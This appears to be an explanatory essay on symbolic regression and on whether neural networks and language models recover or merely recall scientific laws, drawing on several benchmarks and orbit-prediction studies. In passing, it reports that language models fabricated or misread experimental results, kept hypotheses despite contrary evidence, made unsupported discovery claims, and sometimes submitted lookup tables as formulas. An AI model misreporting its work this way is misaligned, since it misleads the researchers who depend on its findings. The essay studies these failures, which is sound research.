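Irrelevant variables don't change the law, but they give a search many more formulas to consider. When they were added, PySR's recovery rate on the easy SRSD problems fell from 60% to 20%. Its rate of accurate fits fell just as far, so a user would have noticed a problem. SBP-GP's rate of accurate fits barely changed, but its recovery rate fell to zero, so all of its well-fitting formulas were lookalikes.

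Other programs start with a weighted blend of several operations at each position in a formula, adjust the weights gradually, and then commit to one operation per position. In *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression* (2026), 77% of 5,376 runs reached a low error with the blend, but only 32% still had a low error after committing, and all of those had found the exact formula. Committing to one formula showed that most of the good fits in the first stage had depended on the blend's extra flexibility.

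### Formula finders that have seen the answer

PySR starts from scratch on each problem. Other programs are pre-trained. Their developers generate many random formulas, compute data from each, and train a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) to predict the formula from the data. The program can then produce a formula for new data within seconds, symbol by symbol. It may have learned how the shape of the data relates to the parts of a formula, or it may be reproducing a formula from its training data.

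Voigt and colleagues tried to separate memorisation from generalisation. The exact training formulas of existing programs were not public, so they trained their own network, with 86 million adjustable numbers, on up to 16 million formulas. They then tested it on 119 Feynman formulas, about 51% of which were in its training set. The network recovered roughly half of the 119. They attribute 82.6% of these successes to memorisation, because those formulas were in the training set, and the other 17.4% to generalisation. From these percentages, I calculate that the network recovered about 80% of the formulas it had seen and 18% of those it had not.

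The 82.6% is better read as an upper limit on the role of memorisation than as proof that the network succeeded because it had seen the formulas. Its training set consisted mainly of short formulas, which are easier for every program. On random formulas from the same generator, the network recovered nearly the same share of those it had trained on (15%) as of those it had not (13%).

In *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Reproduction Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?*, Sato and Sato (2025) trained a program called NeSymReS on 100,000 formulas, then gave it data from 150 formulas whose structures did not occur in the training set, so only a new structure could be correct. More than 97% of the structures it produced were copies of structures in the training set, and it fit the data much worse than it did with an unfiltered set of formulas. A second program, trained on 1.5 million formulas,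 did little better, with new structures in fewer than 6% of its answers.

Extra computation when the program runs, such as giving it feedback on partial formulas, can reduce the copying. But new formulas are not necessarily better. One method Sato and Sato tried produced many more new formulas but fitted the data less well.

The success of pre-trained programs also depends on the range of the data. Voigt and colleagues found that NeSymReS recovered 31% of the SRBench formulas when the data came from the range used in its training, but only 4% when the data came from outside it. PySR's rate fell only from 45% to 40%. Even on the simple formula y = x², slight noise made nearly all of the pre-trained programs fail.

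Combining the two approaches seems to work better. In MOSAIC-SR, the network's outlines led to the right formula for 30% to 43% of the easy SRSD problems before the searches, and for 83% to 90% after them.

### Units, limits and axioms

A user with a new problem has no known answer to compare a formula with, but can still check it against prior knowledge. The simplest check is whether the formula's units are consistent. PySR can penalise formulas that fail this check (Kabra, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025, *SurfaceBench*). In the tea example, the check rules out 81.7 − t, which subtracts minutes from degrees. It does not rule out the quadratic, because fitted constants can have their own units, such as 1.861 degrees per minute. The check is therefore strict only if the user also restricts the constants.

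Another check is whether the formula behaves correctly at extremes. Tea left standing long enough must approach room temperature, and of the four formulas in the table, only the true law does so. The check needs no measurements beyond the first 35 minutes, but it requires the user to know the correct limit.

A more ambitious check asks whether the formula follows from accepted theory. Kahlmeyer and colleagues describe three systems that bring in reasoning of this kind:

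- AI-Descartes (2023) first generates formulas from data and then uses an automated theorem prover to see whether they follow from a set of axioms. If one does not, the system measures how far it is from a formula that would.
- AI-Hilbert (2024) searches for a formula that both fits the data and follows from the axioms. It handles only laws that can be written with polynomials, but it can supply a proof that a computer can check.
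- AI-Newton (2025) starts without axioms. It looks for quantities that stay constant across experiments, uses them to define concepts such as mass and energy, and builds more general laws from those.

A derivation is strong evidence if the axioms are right, since a lookalike that fits the data is unlikely to follow from them. But this test favours laws that existing theory already implies. Cranmer gives Planck's law of heat radiation as an example of a formula that came from fitting data and only later inspired quantum mechanics. A theorem prover working from the classical physics of 1900 would have rejected Planck's law, because classical physics implies a different formula. Checking its limits would have been more helpful, because it agrees with the classical formula at low frequencies.

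### From old laws to new ones

Kahlmeyer and colleagues argue that the program that most reliably recovers known laws is the most credible for finding new ones. This is a reasonable way to choose between programs. A program that cannot recover a formula with 15 operations from clean data is unlikely to find an unknown formula of that length in noisy data.

Success is harder to interpret because the tests guarantee, as real research does not, that a short formula exists, that the program has the operations it needs, and that the data include every relevant variable. Kahlmeyer and colleagues themselves warn that programs tuned to such tests may become biased towards neat laws and struggle with messier relationships.

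A researcher with a new problem sees only how well a formula fits, so it matters how often a well-fitting formula is the right one. In the SRSD results, PySR's well-fitting formulas were right about 90% of the time on the easy problems (60.0 out of 66.7) and about 11% of the time on the hard ones (4.0 out of 38.0). The researcher does not know in advance which group the new problem resembles.

A preference for familiar formulas can also mislead. Zheng and colleagues generated data from polynomials that approximate log(x + 1). On data from the longer polynomials, MOSAIC-SR returned a logarithm almost identical to log(x + 1). They treat the logarithm as the underlying truth, but if the true law were the polynomial, the program would have found a lookalike.

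Researchers have proposed several ways to make the tests more like real discovery. Cranmer's EmpiricalBench uses formulas that scientists originally found from data, and includes some of the original measurements. Aldeia's 2025 thesis, *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, proposes changes to SRBench and reruns it with newer programs. *SurfaceBench* alters known equations for three-dimensional surfaces so that programs cannot recall them. It compares shapes as well as formulas, because several correct equations can describe the same sphere. Methods that use language models recovered only 4% of its equations exactly, and other methods recovered 6%.

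Another option is to test a formula outside the range of its data, but the new range must be one where the candidates' predictions differ. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of x² and x² + log x, which are almost impossible to tell apart at large x. At x = 100, they differ by less than 0.05%. For the tea, one more reading after an hour would be enough, since the true law predicts 33 °C and the quadratic predicts 41 °C.

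## Language models tested on altered laws

Language models are trained on text that includes textbooks and papers stating the known laws of science. When researchers give a model measurements and ask for the law behind them, it may infer the law from the numbers or recognise the problem and recall a formula from its training, and the answer looks the same either way. Pre-trained symbolic regression programs have a similar weakness, but they receive only numbers, while a language model is usually given the variable names too. Those names can reveal the law, just as anyone who has taken a physics course can write the formula for the force between two masses without any measurements.

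*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* measures how often language models can recall formulas from descriptions of their variables. Ten OpenAI models received the name, unit and typical range of each variable, but no data, and had five tries at each formula. A formula counted as recalled if at least three of the tries had the right form. On average, the models recalled 58.8% of the Feynman formulas, and GPT-6 recalled 76.0%.

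A law that a model recalls may well be the intended one, which is enough for some users. But the recalled formula is a lookalike wherever the familiar law doesn't hold, and recalling a law is no evidence that the model could find one nobody has written down.

### Rewritten equations and missing names

In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent recall by changing the equations. In 111 of their 239 problems, they swapped the output of a Feynman formula with one of its inputs. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, would become a formula for distance, r = √(Gm₁m₂/F). The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. A formula for the speed of a chemical reaction might combine the standard term −kA, where A is a concentration and k a constant, with an invented term such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). The best results in 2025 were 31.5% correct on the rewritten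 equations and 28.1% on those with invented terms, from models now several generations old.

Rewriting a known equation is a fairly weak defence against recall because, as Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) point out in *NewtonBench*, a model can remember the original formula and rearrange it. GPT-4o-mini got 7% of the rewritten equations right without seeing any data, even though Shojaee and colleagues had excluded problems that a language model could solve that way. Invented terms are safer, but GPT-4o proposed them, so other language models may guess them more easily than terms that come from nature.

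Another remedy is to keep the equation unchanged but replace the variables' usual names with neutral labels. *LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on 63 known systems of differential equations. The model recovered 17 of them exactly when it saw the usual names, but only 2 when the variables had labels like x₀ and x₁. The data were the same in both cases, so the names must have been responsible for most of the successes. Not all of their effect comes from recall of the equation, though, since a scientist who knows that a variable is a population can legitimately use that to narrow the search. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets researchers vary how much prior knowledge a model receives.

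Abhyankar and colleagues also use language models in a way that depends less on recall. The model only proposes which operations a formula may contain. PySR then fits candidate equations, and the program requests a new run from a starting state from which the candidates predict very different paths. If two candidates predict paths a distance d apart, at least one of them must miss the true path by d/2 or more. With GPT-4o-mini, this method recovered the form of 70.8% of the equations, compared with 18.7% for PySR on a fixed recording. Most of the improvement came from collecting new data, since PySR reached 62.3% without a language model when another procedure chose new runs for it.

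### Changing a law of nature

Zheng, Tam and colleagues altered 12 well-known laws by changing their operations and exponents, producing 108 new versions. They adjusted the units of a constant in each version to keep the equation's units consistent. For example, if gravity were proportional to 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r², doubling the distance would divide the force by 2.8 instead of 4, and a model that answered with Newton's law would be wrong. Each version appears in three settings, which makes 324 problems. In the simplest setting for gravity, the model chooses the masses and the distance and receives the force. In the other two settings, the law is one part of a larger experiment, such as an orbit, and the model has to work backwards from the outcome using equations it is given.

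In late 2025, GPT-5 recovered 75.9% of the altered laws on average, but only 40.3% of the hardest laws in the most complex setting. Even slight noise lowered the models' scores sharply. Letting models run code raised GPT-4.1's score from 5.8% to 18.9% but slightly lowered the stronger o4-mini's score, from 47.8% to 45.1%. Zheng, Tam and colleagues explain that stronger models with a code tool tended to start refining one formula before they had considered enough alternatives.

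In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) later classified the failures of a small model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on the same problems. The most common error was a claim that the model's own data did not support, such as a misread or fabricated result. In about a quarter of the failures, the model recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. Yu and colleagues then added a running record of which results supported or contradicted each hypothesis, and had the model check its answer against the record before submitting it. With this and other changes, accuracy was up to a fifth higher than with the best competing method.

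An altered law can still be close to the original. A model that recalls Newton's formula already has the right variables and may only have to find a new exponent. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) made this objection in *DiscoverPhysics* and built 22 simulated worlds with much less familiar physics. Some contain invisible particles, or forces that change over time or depend on direction. The model places test particles, receives noisy records of their motion, and then submits both a program that predicts the motion and a written explanation. It passes if its prediction error is below 10% of the natural variation in the motion and its explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Another language model grades the explanation against an expert's marking guide.

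Claude Opus 4.7 did best in May 2026, passing 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5's typical prediction error was about five times lower, but it passed only 36% of the worlds in five attempts. When Wiemann and colleagues allowed more rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving, but its explanations did not improve significantly after four rounds. The model was apparently refining a law it had already chosen. Both models failed on worlds with hidden structure, often because they had run too few experiments. In one run, the model took measurements at too few points in time to detect that the force was changing.

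### Real data and hidden variants

SciLaws-Bench, the benchmark from *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, combines altered laws with tests on real data. Its 118 problems come from current research in six disciplines and draw on 381 papers. Fourteen language models attempted them, with up to 30 turns per problem to run code and compare formulas.

In the setting with real data, a model receives existing measurements or simulation results and tries to find a better formula than the published ones. For most problems, the score for fit is

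1 − ½ × (error of the submitted formula ÷ error of the best published formula)

on held-out data, with a minimum of zero. A formula that ties with the best published one therefore scores 0.5. Scientific validity has a separate score, which is the share of requirements from the literature that the formula meets. For example, a quantity may have to stay positive, or level off at high pressure.

A program that looks like a formula can be a lookup table, which reproduces the data from a long list of stored values without expressing a relation. The benchmark gives a validity score of zero to such programs and to those that use too many fitted constants. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed this check on 9.3% of the problems, and GPT-6 on 0.8%.

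In the other setting, the researchers know the true law because they built it. AI agents proposed changes to a published formula, such as an extra term for how earthquake shaking weakens with distance, and a judge model chose one. The researchers then fitted the constants to real data and added noise based on the deviations in that data. The model being tested starts with no data and can run up to ten batches of simulated experiments. It gets a structure score of 0.25 for finding the right variables or trend, 0.5 for the published form, 0.75 for the published form and most of the added terms, and 1 for the full hidden law.

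| Model | Fit to real data (%) | Scientific validity (%) | Structure of hidden law (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0 | 81.3 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

GPT-6's lead over GPT-5.5 in structure is too large to attribute to the choice of problems. Its leads in fit and validity are not.

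Fit was a poor guide to validity. The researchers compared 9,279 pairs of formulas, each pair submitted for the same problem, and checked whether the formula that fit better was also more valid. It was in 53.6% of pairs, counting ties in validity as half, when 50% would mean no relationship. Ties pull the figure towards 50%, so it may understate how informative fit is when validity differs. But even among pairs with a large difference in fit, of at least 0.4, the agreement was only 66.4%.

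### What recall contributed

The researchers repeated the recall test on these 118 problems with all fourteen models. Every model recalled the best published formula for the same 11 problems, and none recalled it for 46. With real data, models beat the published formula an average of 36% of the time on the problems that none had recalled, compared with 12% on those that all had recalled, where they tended to submit the known formula and tie.

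With hidden variants, recalling the published formula helped models find only the published part of the law. On average, they recovered the published form in 92% of the problems where every model had recalled the formula and 61% of those where none had. They recovered the full hidden law only about 12% to 13% of the time, whether or not they had recalled the formula. GPT-6 did much better, recovering the full law in 42% of all problems and 39% of those where no model had recalled the formula. The clearest example is the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration. All fourteen models found its published form, but none found the full altered law.

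The recall test probably underestimates what the models know, because it shows only which formula they write first. No model recalled the best published formula for one problem on how materials take up carbon dioxide. But after fitting several candidates to the data, GPT-5.5 submitted one that it correctly named as the Tóth isotherm, a known law, so it needed the data to choose the formula but not to invent it. The formula did slightly better than the published reference and also worked for materials that were not in the training data.

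### Good fits to the wrong law

One problem concerns how readily gold nuclei capture neutrons of different energies. The likelihood of capture has a sharp peak, called a resonance, at one energy. Qwen3.7-Max submitted the best-fitting formula, with a score of 0.73, but it included a second resonance near 47 electronvolts that does not exist in the data. The formula met only two of five validity requirements and also failed the lookup-table check.

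A formula can also be scientifically plausible and predict badly. In a problem about the proton's electric form factor, which describes how its charge is distributed, the models had 37 training measurements and had to extrapolate to squared momentum transfers up to about three times the largest in those data. GPT-5.4-mini fitted six types of formula, all with a typical error of about 0.012 on the training data. The five whose predictions are published gave values between 0.84 and 0.86 at the edge of those data, but between 0.09 and 1.02 at the far end of the test range. The formula it submitted met every validity requirement but predicted less accurately than the best published formula. Eight of the fourteen models scored zero for fit on this problem, and seven of those eight had perfect validity scores.

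The atmosphere's carbon dioxide record provides a third kind of mismatch. On the real data, GPT-5.5 submitted a cubic trend with yearly cycles and easily beat the published formula, scoring 0.78. In the altered version, the hidden law was an exponential rise above a constant level. GPT-5.5 fitted an exponential to its experiments, then submitted a quadratic instead:

369.4 + 1.880x + 0.01375x²

where x is the number of years since 2000. This follows the trend from 1958 to 2026, but before about 1932 it turns upwards, and for 1800 it gives 543 parts per million, nearly twice the actual level. The exponential law levels off in the past. The quadratic scored 0.25 for structure.

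In the optics task mentioned earlier, by contrast, GPT-5.5 recovered the hidden law completely in the simulated setting but scored only 0.21 for fit on the real data. Across all the problems, GPT-6's fit on the real data was almost unrelated to its success with the hidden variant (a correlation of 0.06). The two settings use different laws, so a strong relationship wasn't guaranteed, but users can't take a good fit on the real data as a sign that the model will recover the hidden variant.

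### Better laws than the ones submitted

In the carbon dioxide problem, GPT-5.5 had tried the right type of law and rejected it. To find out how common this is, the researchers reran the code from 66 of the real-data problems and scored the formulas each model had tried. On average, the best formula GPT-5.4-mini tried scored 0.14 higher for fit than the one it submitted. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was 0.03 to 0.04. Several models had tried formulas of similar quality, but the quality of what they submitted differed considerably.

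Some gap is unavoidable, because the researchers identified the best formula using held-out data that the model did not have. On the proton problem, the model could not have told from the 37 measurements which of six equally good fits would extrapolate best. But models also missed improvements for other reasons. The researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini 20 times on every problem and had it choose among its own final answers. In 60% of its choices from groups of five, another answer was at least as good on both fit and validity and better on one. Going from five attempts to 20 raised the best available fit by 4.5 points and the best validity by 5.3, but the answers it chose improved by less than two points on either.

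This matters for anyone who plans to run a model many times and keep the best law, because more attempts produce better candidates but the user still needs a way to recognise them.

### Judges, supplied variables and unprompted discovery

GPT-5.4-mini, one of the fourteen models tested, also judged the submissions for validity and structure. Five experts rechecked 135 submissions for each score without seeing the model's verdicts. The model matched their combined verdict on 92% of the validity requirements. Its structure score was identical to theirs in 66.7% of cases and within one level in 98.5%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82 for validity and 0.84 for structure, about as high as between the experts themselves. The average structure scores are therefore fairly trustworthy. The 42% for full recovery is less certain, because a one-level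 error can turn a partial recovery into a full one.

Like most tests of symbolic regression, the benchmark uses only short formulas and supplies the variables. Scientists often have to work out what to measure, and may first have to notice that there is something to explain.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, removed this help. They placed 12 models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes and let them explore, without setting a task or mentioning that the physics might be unusual. Each of 14 rooms had one altered law. A discovery counted only if the reported law was correct and the model's own experiments supported it. GPT-6-Astra succeeded in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. When told to look for altered laws and given a clue about each room, GPT-6-Astra succeeded in 28.6% of its runs.

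The models differed sharply on the two requirements. Experiments supported GPT-6-Astra's claims in 97.6% of its reports, but it often stopped before establishing the full law. Claude Opus 5 identified the correct law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports had adequate experimental support. In a room with ordinary physics, a judge model rejected 13 of the 36 reports for false or unsupported claims. For example, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a grey floor tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. The ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result.

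## Orbit predictors that did and did not learn gravity

Unlike a language model, a network trained only on planetary positions cannot have learned the law of gravity from a textbook, so anything it encodes about gravity must come from the data and from the way it learns. Several groups have trained such networks since 2022, and they disagree about what the networks learned.

The dispute draws on the contrast between Kepler's ellipses and Newton's gravitation. For one planet and one star, both predict the same path, an ellipse with the star at one focus. Only Newton's gravitation accounts for the small disturbances that planets cause in one another's orbits.

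### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded the bodies' positions weekly or every six months and sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins spanning 100 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun). The transformer learned to predict the next position in the sequence, as a language model predicts the next word.

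The network's R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between recordings, and repeating a planet's last position gives about 0.998. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that baseline's, and still roughly 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

The kind of function that a learning system tends to settle on when the data leave several open is its inductive bias. A physicist who saw a few values of an unknown quantity in a solar system would probably try to explain them in terms of masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues designed a test, the inductive bias probe, of whether a network generalises in the same way:

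1. Choose the state that determines everything else according to the postulated law. For a planet and a star in a plane, it consists of six numbers: two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity.
2. Make many small datasets whose outputs depend only on that state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means continuing its training briefly on the new task.
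4. Have every copy predict the outputs for the same new inputs, and check whether inputs with similar states get similar predictions.

The scoring is simplest when there are only a few states and every output is 0 or 1. Let m(x) be a fine-tuned copy's prediction for the input x. The two scores, averaged over datasets and pairs of inputs, are

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ have the same state)

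distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ have different states)

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line and can step right, step left or stay. The sequences "right, left" and "stay, stay" both end at position 1, while "right, stay" ends at position 2. Each dataset gives every position a random label, 0 or 1. A network that tracks position always gives the first two sequences the same label, so it scores 1 for respecting state. It gives "right, stay" the same label as the other two only when positions 1 and 2 happen to share a label, which is half the time, so it scores 0.5 for distinguishing state.

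A network that uses only the last move always gives "stay, stay" and "right, stay" the same label, even though they lead to different positions. It gives the same label only about half the time to "right, left" and "stay, stay", which lead to the same position. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

On a line with five positions, a transformer predicted only legal moves but scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates an internal memory at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In the board game Othello, where the state is the board, 99.9% of the transformer's predicted moves were legal, but it scored 0.70 and 0.62. Networks trained on Othello tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves, which is all that the training task requires.

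Networks with better scores generally learned new tasks about the board more easily, but the scores do not measure everything a network gains from training. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 on Othello, no worse than the trained one on either measure. After fine-tuning, however, it correctly identified which player had more pieces only 75% of the time, compared with 96% for the trained one.

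Vafa and colleagues made 100 orbit datasets of 100 examples each, in which the outputs were weighted sums of the six numbers in the state. For each pair of inputs, they compared the difference between the network's two predictions with the difference between those of an oracle, a simple model that received the true state as its input. The two differences should have risen together, but the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

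### Five formulas from one network

Vafa and colleagues also tested for gravity directly. They fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the remaining force vectors poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems and two labelled moments from each of 1,000 test systems. They ran PySR on its predictions for five random samples of 1,000 moments each from the test systems. The correct formula is m₁m₂/r², up to a constant.

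| Sample | Formula that PySR found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The oracle for this test predicted forces by averaging those from the two labelled cases with the most similar true states. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

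Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes one fixed function. If a short formula described that function, PySR should have found roughly the same formula each time. The more cautious conclusion is that no short formula fits the predictions well, which still means the network did not apply Newton's law.

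### What the recordings left out

Vafa and colleagues omitted the forces between planets, which are much weaker than the star's pull, and computed each path by solving Kepler's equation. Every path in the training data is therefore an ellipse, apart from rounding. A rule that continues ellipses always predicts these paths correctly, so no amount of such data could favour Newton's law over it. The outcome depended entirely on the network's inductive bias, which the researchers wanted to measure. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether a transformer would learn gravity from data that ellipses do not fit.

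The recordings also do not reveal how heavy the planets are. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but so is its resistance to acceleration, so the mass cancels out of its motion. At best, an orbit reveals the sum of the two masses, because a planet's period T and the half-length a of its ellipse obey

T² = 4π²a³ / (G(M + m))

where M is the star's mass and m the planet's. The heaviest planets in the simulation had a thousandth of the sun's mass. Around a star like the sun, that would shorten the period by only 0.05%, and a single orbit does not show how the sum divides between star and planet. A planet's mass would be visible in its pull on the other bodies, but the simulation left out its pull on other planets, and the appendix describes the star's movement as negligible.

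No network could therefore work out the strength of the force from these recordings alone. The two labelled moments from each test system contain the missing constant, but the network would have had to memorise a separate one for every system. The oracle received the masses directly, so comparing the network with it is unfair in this test.

But the missing masses do not explain all of the failures. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the strongest one on each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the masses. The model only had to predict forces that pointed at the sun and shrank with the square of the distance.

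As a control, the researchers trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, which circled their common centre of mass. The masses can be inferred from these orbits, because the bodies' distances from the centre give the ratio of the masses and the period gives the sum. The network still did poorly on the probe, and PySR found a force proportional to m₁/exp(r). Some of these recordings were not very informative. If the bodies are 20 AU apart and have a combined mass of 0.01 solar masses, gravity changes their separation by only about three bins over the ten years of a weekly recording. But the recordings at six-month intervals cover about 250 years.

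### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the rounding of coordinates into bins. The network represents each bin by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is random at the start of training, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a linear model that reads a quantity out of a network's internal numbers, to recover each coordinate from its embedding, and the R² was only about 0.86. On the resulting map, a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds.

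A network needs accurate positions to compute distance, and needs distance to compute force. The poor map also makes the inductive bias probe harder to interpret. The outputs in that test were sums of positions, velocities and masses, so a network could fail because it represents positions badly, regardless of what it has learned about gravity. However, the embeddings are only the network's first layer. Later layers must contain more precise positions in some form, or its predictions could not have been so accurate.

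Using fewer bins or more data improves the map. In smaller experiments with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of positions in the training data. With ten times as many bins, a network needs about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

Another solution is to give the network exact coordinates instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that accumulated until the planet fell into the sun or flew off. They fixed this by adding noise to the past positions during training, as some developers of learned simulators do. With the right amount of noise, exact coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every size of training set they tried.

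The network then learned different things depending on its context, the number of recent positions it could use. Liu and colleagues trained networks on single planets orbiting a fixed star, then used linear probes to look for quantities describing the force and quantities describing the ellipse (its half-length, half-width, and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation).

| | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
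|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error of long predictions | higher | lower |

Newton's law gives a planet's acceleration, so two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one. With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue it. Networks with intermediate contexts fell between these two methods. Liu and colleagues attribute the long-context network's lower error to the ellipse method being less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing the network with the lower prediction error would therefore have picked the one that resembles Kepler's account. That network is the lookalike because its method fails as soon as another body disturbs the orbit.

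Liu and colleagues conclude that the short-context network learned Newton's law, but the probe is weaker evidence for this than an R² of 0.999 suggests. For a short time step Δt,

next position − 2 × current position + previous position ≈ acceleration × Δt²

The acceleration is the force per unit of mass. A linear probe can therefore read the force from any network whose internal numbers contain the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next, however the network arrived at that prediction. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 in the units of the experiment, the approximation is off by about 0.3%. It is much worse for planets that pass close to the star, so it does not fully account for the 0.999.

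A short context does not rule out ellipses either. The star's pull was the same in every simulation, and two positions are normally enough to determine the ellipse if the pull and the time step are known. The probes show that the force is easier to read from one network and the ellipse from the other, but not which quantity either network uses to make its predictions.

### Reading the force without retraining

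Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the original experiment's use of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the network, so it may destroy the knowledge being measured. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but kept the trained network fixed and used only a linear probe on one of its later layers. They then tested it on 50 sets of orbits outside the training conditions.

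The probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so the network had made the force considerably easier to read. After full fine-tuning, the correlation fell to 0.05. Fine-tuning also weakened the traces of the planet's speed and distance in the network but left those of its mass intact. Internò and colleagues attribute these changes to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

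This could explain the poor force arrows for our own solar system, which has only one star. It explains the five formulas less well, because the 9,000 systems in that test had stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. The fixed network also did not closely match Newton's law. The probe's average error was 24.5%, and symbolic regression on its estimates produced a formula with a 1/r² term plus a leftover function of the distance and the star's mass.

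Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained networks to simulate a supernova, and none of them predicted it well. Linear probes for the supernova's internal energy reached correlations of about 0.2 at best, but full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. The network had apparently learned the new task from the fine-tuning data.

The two groups' results are compatible, because the force can be fairly easy to read from a network that does not build on it when learning something new. Researchers who plan to fine-tune an orbit predictor for other problems in mechanics need it to build on the force, and Internò and colleagues do not show that it does. But their result does count against the claim in the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* that the law is "impossible to learn" without suitable inductive biases, since an ordinary transformer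 with binned coordinates and a long context had learned at least something closely related to the force.

### Building in Newton's laws of motion

Three years before the transformer experiments, a different kind of network led researchers to the correct law. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) used 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies in the real solar system (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals.

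Their graph network treats each body as a node and each pair of bodies as a link. For every link, a small neural network computes an interaction from the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number for each body. The model applies the interaction to one body and its opposite to the other, as Newton's third law requires. It then adds up the interactions on each body and divides by the body's adjustable number to get the acceleration. This is Newton's second law, with the adjustable number as the mass. Training adjusts the small network and the masses together.

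The researchers then ran PySR on the small network's outputs. Out of more than a hundred million candidates, the formula with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's:

F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement, so the strength falls with the square of the distance. They put this formula in place of the small network and fitted the masses again, which reduced the average error in the masses from about 9.1% to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted off after several months.

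The network had little opportunity to learn Kepler's account instead. It received no past positions, so it could not fit an ellipse to them, and it had to calculate its answer as a sum of forces between pairs of bodies. The data only had to determine how the force depends on the distance and the masses. Lemos and colleagues write that their success was possible only because of the built-in assumptions.

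The planets' masses were a problem here too, because the estimates were poor for bodies with little influence on others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. In the simulated systems of Vafa and colleagues, every planet had little influence on other bodies.

Liu and colleagues built in much less: that nearby positions are similar, that predictions should withstand small errors, and that the recent past is enough to predict the next position. But they knew which law they were looking for. Researchers studying an unknown system could not be sure that two past positions are enough, and the prediction errors in the orbit experiment would have given them reason to choose the longer context.

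### A push or another planet

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that learned Newton's law would work in situations far outside its training data, while an ellipse-fitting network would not. One way to test this is to give a planet a sudden push. Suppose the planet circles its star at a distance of 1, and a push along its path makes it 10% faster. Under Newton's law, its new orbit reaches a distance of 1.53 and takes 42% longer. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix points from both orbits until the old ones dropped out of its context. A network that uses only the last two positions would predict correctly again almost immediately.

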